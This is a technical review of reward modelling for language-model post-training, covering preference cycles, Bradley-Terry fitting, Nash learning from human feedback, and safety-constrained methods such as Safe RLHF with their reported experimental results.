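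The cycle arises from counting votes. A designer who knew each rater's utilities could combine them in a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, to get a single score with no cycle. But comparisons don't reveal how strongly raters feel. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that if each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can distinguish the two populations under mild conditions.

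### Disagreement without a cycle

If 60% of raters prefer a formal reply and 40% prefer a casual one, a single score can predict both percentages. But without a KL penalty, a model that maximises this score always replies formally, so the 40% who prefer a casual reply never get one.

With three or more responses, fitting can also rank one response above another that most raters prefer. Halpern and colleagues show that if every response can have its own score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average share of raters who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. If both alternatives are equally likely to be drawn, B's Borda score is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. The fit therefore ranks B first, although three of the five raters prefer A to B.

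| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Sum of shares | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to each of the other responses, and some score ranks A first, but the fitted score ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. At the best fit, each response's predicted shares must add up to its actual total, and B gains more from its unanimous win over C than A gains from two narrow wins.

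Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. Two of the five raters put A last, and none put B last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours widely acceptable responses, and critics object that it rewards blandness. Some developers replace the raters' choices with the majority vote on each pair before fitting. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which orders responses by how many pairs they win, so A comes first.

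The Borda score also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose we add three paraphrases of B, and raters treat them exactly like B and split evenly between any two versions. The sum of shares is now 3.0 for A and 2.9 for B, so A moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the designer has to decide how to measure closeness.

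### Scoring functions that are too simple

A reward model computes scores from features of the text rather than setting each response's score independently, so it may be unable to reproduce a ranking on which all the raters agree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. A score that is linear in this feature can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle response first. If the feature is length, a linear score can't express a unanimous preference for the medium-length reply.

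More features help, but the fitting method can still fail. Halpern and colleagues review a theorem showing that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss can reverse a preference that every rater shares. All the comparisons share the same parameters, so the fit may rank one pair wrongly to do better on others.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured such reversals in data from the Habermas Machine project, where groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted linear scores with 768 features to 500 topics at a time. After they set aside enough majority preferences to break any cycles, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.5% of the remaining unanimous and majority preferences. With a method that directly penalises reversals, the figure was 1.4%. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2% and 0.4%. Both methods used linear scores on the same features,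 so most of the Bradley-Terry reversals came from its training objective rather than from the limits of linear scores. They tested both methods on the preferences used for fitting, so the results don't show which would do better on new responses.

### Richer representations expose more cycles

A typical reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then computes the score from that. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the choice of embedding affects the excess loss, which measures how far the model's predicted percentages are from the true ones. They split it exactly into two parts:

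$$\text{excess loss} = \text{embedding loss} + \text{agreement cost}.$$

The embedding loss is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost measures how badly the score fits the preferences the embedding preserves.

In the three-rater cycle, suppose the embedding can't distinguish A from C. A third of raters prefer B to A and two thirds prefer B to C, so B wins half its comparisons with the merged pair. This hides the cycle, and all the excess loss is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three responses, the cycle reappears and all the excess loss is agreement cost.

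Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human comparisons of chatbot replies. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so they conclude that the richest embedding can be a poor choice.

The decomposition alone doesn't justify that conclusion. In the cycle example, the best score ties all three responses under either embedding, and the total loss is the same. More generally, if a larger embedding keeps all the information in a smaller one, the score can ignore the added detail, so the lowest achievable total loss can't rise. Richer embeddings only reveal existing conflicts between raters that coarser ones hide. Any rise in the experiments must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting.

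### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three raters, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each rater strictly ranks all the responses and that the rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. They consider two kinds of distribution. In the first, all rankings are equally likely. In the second, each rater picks a favourite with probabilities proportional to fixed weights, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so that none becomes negligible compared with the others.

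The theorem concerns the chance of at least one cycle, so most comparisons can still be consistent. With three raters and equally likely rankings, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings of three responses form a cycle, or 5.6%. But 100 responses contain 161,700 groups of three, and about 9,000 of these would form cycles on average. A score that agrees with every majority is then practically impossible, even though about 94% of the groups contain no cycle. In Liu and colleagues' simulation for large populations, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings of three responses are cyclic.

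Real raters share standards, which should make cycles rarer. For example, if raters differ only in how long they think a reply should be, and like a reply less the further it is from that length, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

Real elections provide some evidence. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that in 86% of its elections, one candidate beat every other in head-to-head majority votes. In another 8%, at least one candidate lost to nobody but tied with somebody. In the remaining 6%, every candidate lost to somebody, so there must have been a cycle. The share of elections with cycles may be higher, because cycles can also occur among candidates below the winner. The rates also vary by subject, with an outright winner in only 37% of the elections that ranked cities.

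Most evidence from language models isn't about cycles in pooled human judgments. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers to questions and found cyclic choices at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, but these are inconsistencies within one judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cycles can also come from pooling, when its repeated answers mix several consistent orderings. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested its alternative to scalar rewards on cycles that the researchers built by switching criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness, so its data can't show how often cycles occur naturally.

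A cycle also matters less when its majorities are small. If each majority is 51%, a score that ties all the responses is off by one percentage point per pair, and its excess loss per comparison is about 280 times smaller than in the three-rater cycle. With a few hundred raters, such a cycle could easily be noise. The best defence of scalar rewards is therefore that strong cycles may be uncommon. If they are, a better method of fitting the score would correct more errors than abandoning the single score.

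### Optimising against comparisons directly

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do abandon the score. They train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates the share of people who prefer one to the other. It can represent cycles because it never has to give a response a score of its own. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

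where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and it guarantees that people prefer no rival policy more than half the time. In the three-rater cycle, the solution is to produce A, B and C equally often. Any single response would lose to some rival two thirds of the time.

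Mixing responses in this way doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium produces only that response. In the five-rater example that response is A, which two raters rank last, and in the earlier example it is the formal reply.

Halpern and colleagues compare the best achievable average utility with what a method achieves in the worst case. They assume that raters' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\eta$ measuring how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large $\eta$, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the method's is about $\eta/2$ for Nash learning, and no method that sees one comparison per rater can do better. For a fitted reward, the ratio is at least about $\eta$.

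With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is unique. Munos and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches it, with the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, but the guarantee holds only when the policy is a table of probabilities, not a neural network. In a summarisation test judged by a language model, the best version of their method beat a model trained on an ordinary reward about 60% of the time. The researchers say the test wasn't meant to show that their method is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference.

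### Comparisons in long tasks

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that act over many steps. It defines a Markov decision contest, which is an MDP in which a preference margin $M$ replaces the reward. The margin measures how much better one state-action pair is than another, and swapping the pairs reverses its sign. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero, with each policy's pairs weighted by how often they occur in the long run.

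Even one person's preferences can be impossible to reproduce with a single score. Suppose someone compares a robot's behaviours by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Behaviours that score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) then form a cycle in which the person prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some stationary policy is optimal even among policies with memory, though it may have to randomise. A linear program can find one in polynomial time, as in an ordinary MDP. Both results require a finite environment where each policy has a single recurring group of states, as does Ortner's result on combining optimal policies. If the agent also doesn't revisit states in a fixed cycle, a simpler iterative method approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$, where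 $K$ is the number of rounds.

They tested neural-network versions of that method on 13 simulated control tasks, none involving language models, and report faster learning overall than with an earlier preference-based algorithm. But 11 of the tasks used ordinary rewards, expressed as differences, so only two tested preferences that no scalar can represent.

A contest removes the scalar restriction but keeps the Markov one, because $M$ compares single steps. As a result, it cannot express the "use each action once" task when the agent alternates between two states forever. The task requires $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ to each beat $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$, so all four average margins would have to be positive. But the long-run frequencies of the two good policies add up to the same totals as those of the two bad ones. The sum of the four margins is therefore the margin of these totals against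 themselves, which is always zero, so the four margins cannot all be positive.

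## Post-training with constraints and separate rewards

A developer who doesn't trust one score to balance helpfulness against safety can train a separate reward model for each. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025), early chatbot projects used one reward model for both goals, while later projects trained two and either combined their scores or used the safety score as a constraint. The paper's review covers company work published up to 2024, so it doesn't show how companies train their current models.

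Two scores may give better information about each response than one, but that doesn't mean they can achieve anything that a well-chosen combination of the two could not.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that most later work uses as its baseline. Raters compared responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model $r$. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model $c$, which should score unsafe responses above 0 and safe ones below 0. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

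Dai and colleagues originally wanted to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between improving the language model on $r - \lambda c$, with a KL penalty, and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the average cost within the limit.

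The researchers applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Each round used new comparisons, and from the second round on, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators found the final model more helpful. The procedure as a whole clearly worked, but much of the improvement could have come from the new data.

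The evidence for separate labels is better. Raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. More consistent labels produce better scores, and a developer could keep that advantage while adding the two scores with a fixed weight.

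### A fixed weight with the same optimum

At any fixed $\lambda$, the model trains on a single scalar reward, $r - \lambda c$. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the best constrained policy may only tie with others, even at the right multiplier. The KL penalty removes such ties. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if some model stays strictly within the cost limit, there is a multiplier $\lambda^*$ for which the best constrained model is also the unique optimum for the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ with the same KL penalty.

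*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a small example of how precise the weight $\lambda$ has to be. A model chooses between responses A and B. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, but the model may choose A at most 30% of the time. The reference model chooses A 30% of the time, and $\beta = 0.05$. The combined reward is $1 - 0.7\lambda$ for A and $0.3\lambda$ for B. At $\lambda = 1$ both earn 0.3, so the model stays at the reference distribution, which is the constrained optimum.

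| Fixed multiplier | How often the optimal model chooses A |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 34% |
| 1.00 | 30% |
| 1.10 | 5% |

The average cost falls at a rate of $\text{Var}(c)/\beta$ as $\lambda$ rises, where $\text{Var}(c)$ is the variance of the cost under the current optimal model. With a weak KL penalty (small $\beta$), a small error in $\lambda$ can therefore push the average cost over its limit or make the model much less helpful. Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically spares the developer from searching for the right value. It also lets the developer specify an acceptable average cost, which is easier to explain than an exchange rate between two learned scores.

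Adjusting the multiplier also helps when training stops short of the optimum. At $\lambda = 1$, the fixed objective ranks a model that chooses A 35% of the time above one that chooses it 20% of the time, because the first is closer to the reference model, but only the second meets the limit. The single reward therefore ranks these imperfect models in the wrong order, even though its optimum is correct. An adjustable multiplier would increase in response to the first model's violation.

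Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. Some fixed weight has the same optimum as Safe RLHF, so the difference must come from a weight they didn't try or from how training proceeds. A changing multiplier might, for example, reach a better model in the same number of steps. Researchers could find out which by retraining the model with the multiplier fixed from the start at the value where Safe RLHF settled.

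The inference-time study tested fixed weights without retraining. It estimated $\lambda^*$ from a small set of prompts, sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest $r - \lambda^* c$. For Llama 3.2-3B, the estimate was 0.6. Lower weights led to responses that exceeded the cost limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance overall, but it retrained the model, so the comparison is mainly between retraining and selection.

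### What a limit on average cost permits

Suppose 1% of prompts ask for something dangerous. A model complies with all of them, at a cost of 50 each, and gives harmless answers to the rest, at a cost of −1 each. Its average cost is $0.01 \times 50 - 0.99 = -0.49$, which meets a limit of 0 because the harmless answers offset the harmful ones. Adding more harmless prompts to the training data would lower the average further without making any dangerous answer safer.

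This can happen with real cost scores too. In experiments from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the starting model had an average cost of about 0, which roughly meets the usual limit, yet the cost model classified 45% of its responses as unsafe.

A model may also appear to meet the limit only because of sampling error, a weakness that the 2025 high-confidence method addresses. It trains the model under a limit made stricter by a margin proportional to the standard deviation of the costs. It then tests the model on held-out prompts and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the original limit. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most a chosen level, such as 10%. The guarantee still covers only the average cost, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble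 those in the test.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 runs with the smallest model, it never returned a model that broke the limit, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed. In another test, with one run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the three loosest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the new method's answer more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, and the new method's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with the rest tied. Giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit might have achieved part of this.

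The zero point is also a problem. The researchers trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding the same number to every cost doesn't change any comparison, so nothing in this training makes a cost of 0 mark the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the statistical guarantee is meaningful only to the extent that it does.

### Penalising the most harmful responses

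*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* replaces the average cost with the whole distribution of costs. Suppose each model's responses are ranked from lowest cost to highest. Stochastic dominance here means that the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank. The training constraint is looser. It adds up the improvements at ranks where the new model is better, ignores ranks where it is worse, and requires the total to reach a set level (10 in the experiments).

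With equal weight on every rank, this is weaker than a limit on the average. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, while the new model has a cost of −20 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The improvements add up to 19.8, which is enough, although the average cost has fallen by only 9.8. The paper's guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no rank gets worse. The paper says this is typically almost true by the end of training.

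Other versions give more weight to the ranks with the highest costs. The paper compares Qwen2.5-3B models trained with several weightings against Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. It also evaluates the trained models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content, with GPT-4o-mini judging which response is less harmful.

| Method | Responses the cost model judged safe | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
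| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% and 40% |
| One rank only | 88% | 40% and 32% |
| Costliest ranks only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% and 25% |
| Weights rising exponentially with rank | 96% | 28% and 20% |

Equal weights brought no improvement, as the looseness of the constraint would suggest. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but fewer unsafe responses. A larger weight on cost in $r - \lambda c$ would have lowered the average cost, and a smaller one would probably have made the worst responses more common. Among these studies, this result is the best evidence of a gain that changing the weight could not have produced.

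However, a different single reward could plausibly have produced this result. During training, the method in effect adds a bonus to the helpfulness reward for each of several cost levels that a response stays below. Once those levels and bonuses settle, the reward has the form $r - f(c)$, where $f$ is a non-linear function of cost. The experiment is therefore evidence against a linear penalty on cost, but not against scalar rewards. It is also small, with one model and three runs per method, and the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

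Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit $d$:

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_c(\pi) - d,\, 0\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the average reward and cost. They prove that if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the optimum exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best model within the limit. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. (The proof needs rewards that are never negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the required penalty doubles.) In training, this amounts to a multiplier with two settings, $\lambda$ when the average is over the limit and 0 when it isn't. It also has the averaging problem, since the model that complies with every dangerous request would pay no penalty.

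For choosing among sampled responses, Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty to each response separately:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(c(x,y) - d,\, 0\big).$$

This is a single scalar reward in which very safe answers can't offset harmful ones. With $d = 0$, the 1% of dangerous answers in the earlier example would contribute an average penalty of $0.5\lambda$.

Pandit and colleagues had human evaluators compare their trained model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won about 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. But they had also changed the cost model, which could explain the difference. Of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, the original cost model classified only 94 as safe. The new one classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. They leave separating the effects of the cost model and the penalty to future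 work.

Their test of different penalties looks more like ordinary tuning. A multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) in the unsafe range. A fixed multiplier of 30 moved every response into the safe range but made many of them much less helpful.

### Steadier training and mixed policies

Repeatedly adjusting a multiplier can make training oscillate. In the example with responses A and B, Li and colleagues found that the standard method kept oscillating around the solution at a step size of 0.6. Their method, which predicts the next change from the latest ones, converged to the solution. They prove that the final model, not just an average over training, approaches the optimum, though some error remains for neural networks. They also tested both methods on Alpaca-7B, using large step sizes to destabilise the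 standard one. Their method met the safety limit and scored better than the standard method on both reward and safety. Both methods are designed to reach the same optimum, so the result concerns stability rather than what rewards can express.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that adding rewards together makes conflicting goals compete within each training update. They instead train a "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy for responses that fail on any of them. All the policies share one network. To generate text, the system adds the positive policies' next-token scores with adjustable weights and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores.

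Despite the title, the paper's derivation starts from a single combined reward, a weighted sum of the individual rewards minus a penalty that grows when any of them is low. The ideal mixture of policies is exactly the optimum for that reward with a KL penalty. Mixing next-token scores only approximates this ideal mixture, because the exact next-token probabilities depend on every possible continuation.

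The gains were largest for the weakest model. On science questions, the method's overall score was 62.7 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, against 45.0 for the best alternative. Much of that lead came from following the required answer format. For Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was only 69.3 to 68.7. In helpfulness and safety tests on the same Qwen model, the method's average scores were 3.41 against 3.26, 3.65 against 3.53 and 5.61 against 5.57.

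Liang and colleagues ran a further tool-use experiment for 6,000 steps. Their method was close to its best after about 3,000, while the alternatives needed more than 6,000 to approach convergence. This is good evidence that their method learns faster, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would have ended up worse. A more distinctive advantage is that users can change the balance between correctness, format and length after training. Giving more weight to one of them improved it without retraining.

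### Is one reward enough in practice?

The case for a single reward is strong if the aim is only to reach a particular final model. As shown earlier, a single reward with a KL penalty can make the output distribution of any ordinary language model uniquely optimal, including any model these methods produce. To limit average cost, the developer only needs to give cost the right weight in that reward. To discourage rare severe harm, a cost penalty that rises steeply for the worst responses may be enough. Constraints are useful because the right weight or penalty curve is hard to know before training.

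Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a scalar objective is valid only if the goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against one another. They deny, for example, that a sufficiently helpful answer could make up for a privacy violation. A scalar reward can handle changing contexts if it takes the whole prompt as input, because it can then give privacy a large weight in one conversation and none in another. The objection to trade-offs is more serious, but it also applies to Safe RLHF. At the constrained optimum, the model still trades harm against helpfulness at the rate $\lambda^*$, so a more harmful response can be more likely than a safer one if it is helpful enough.
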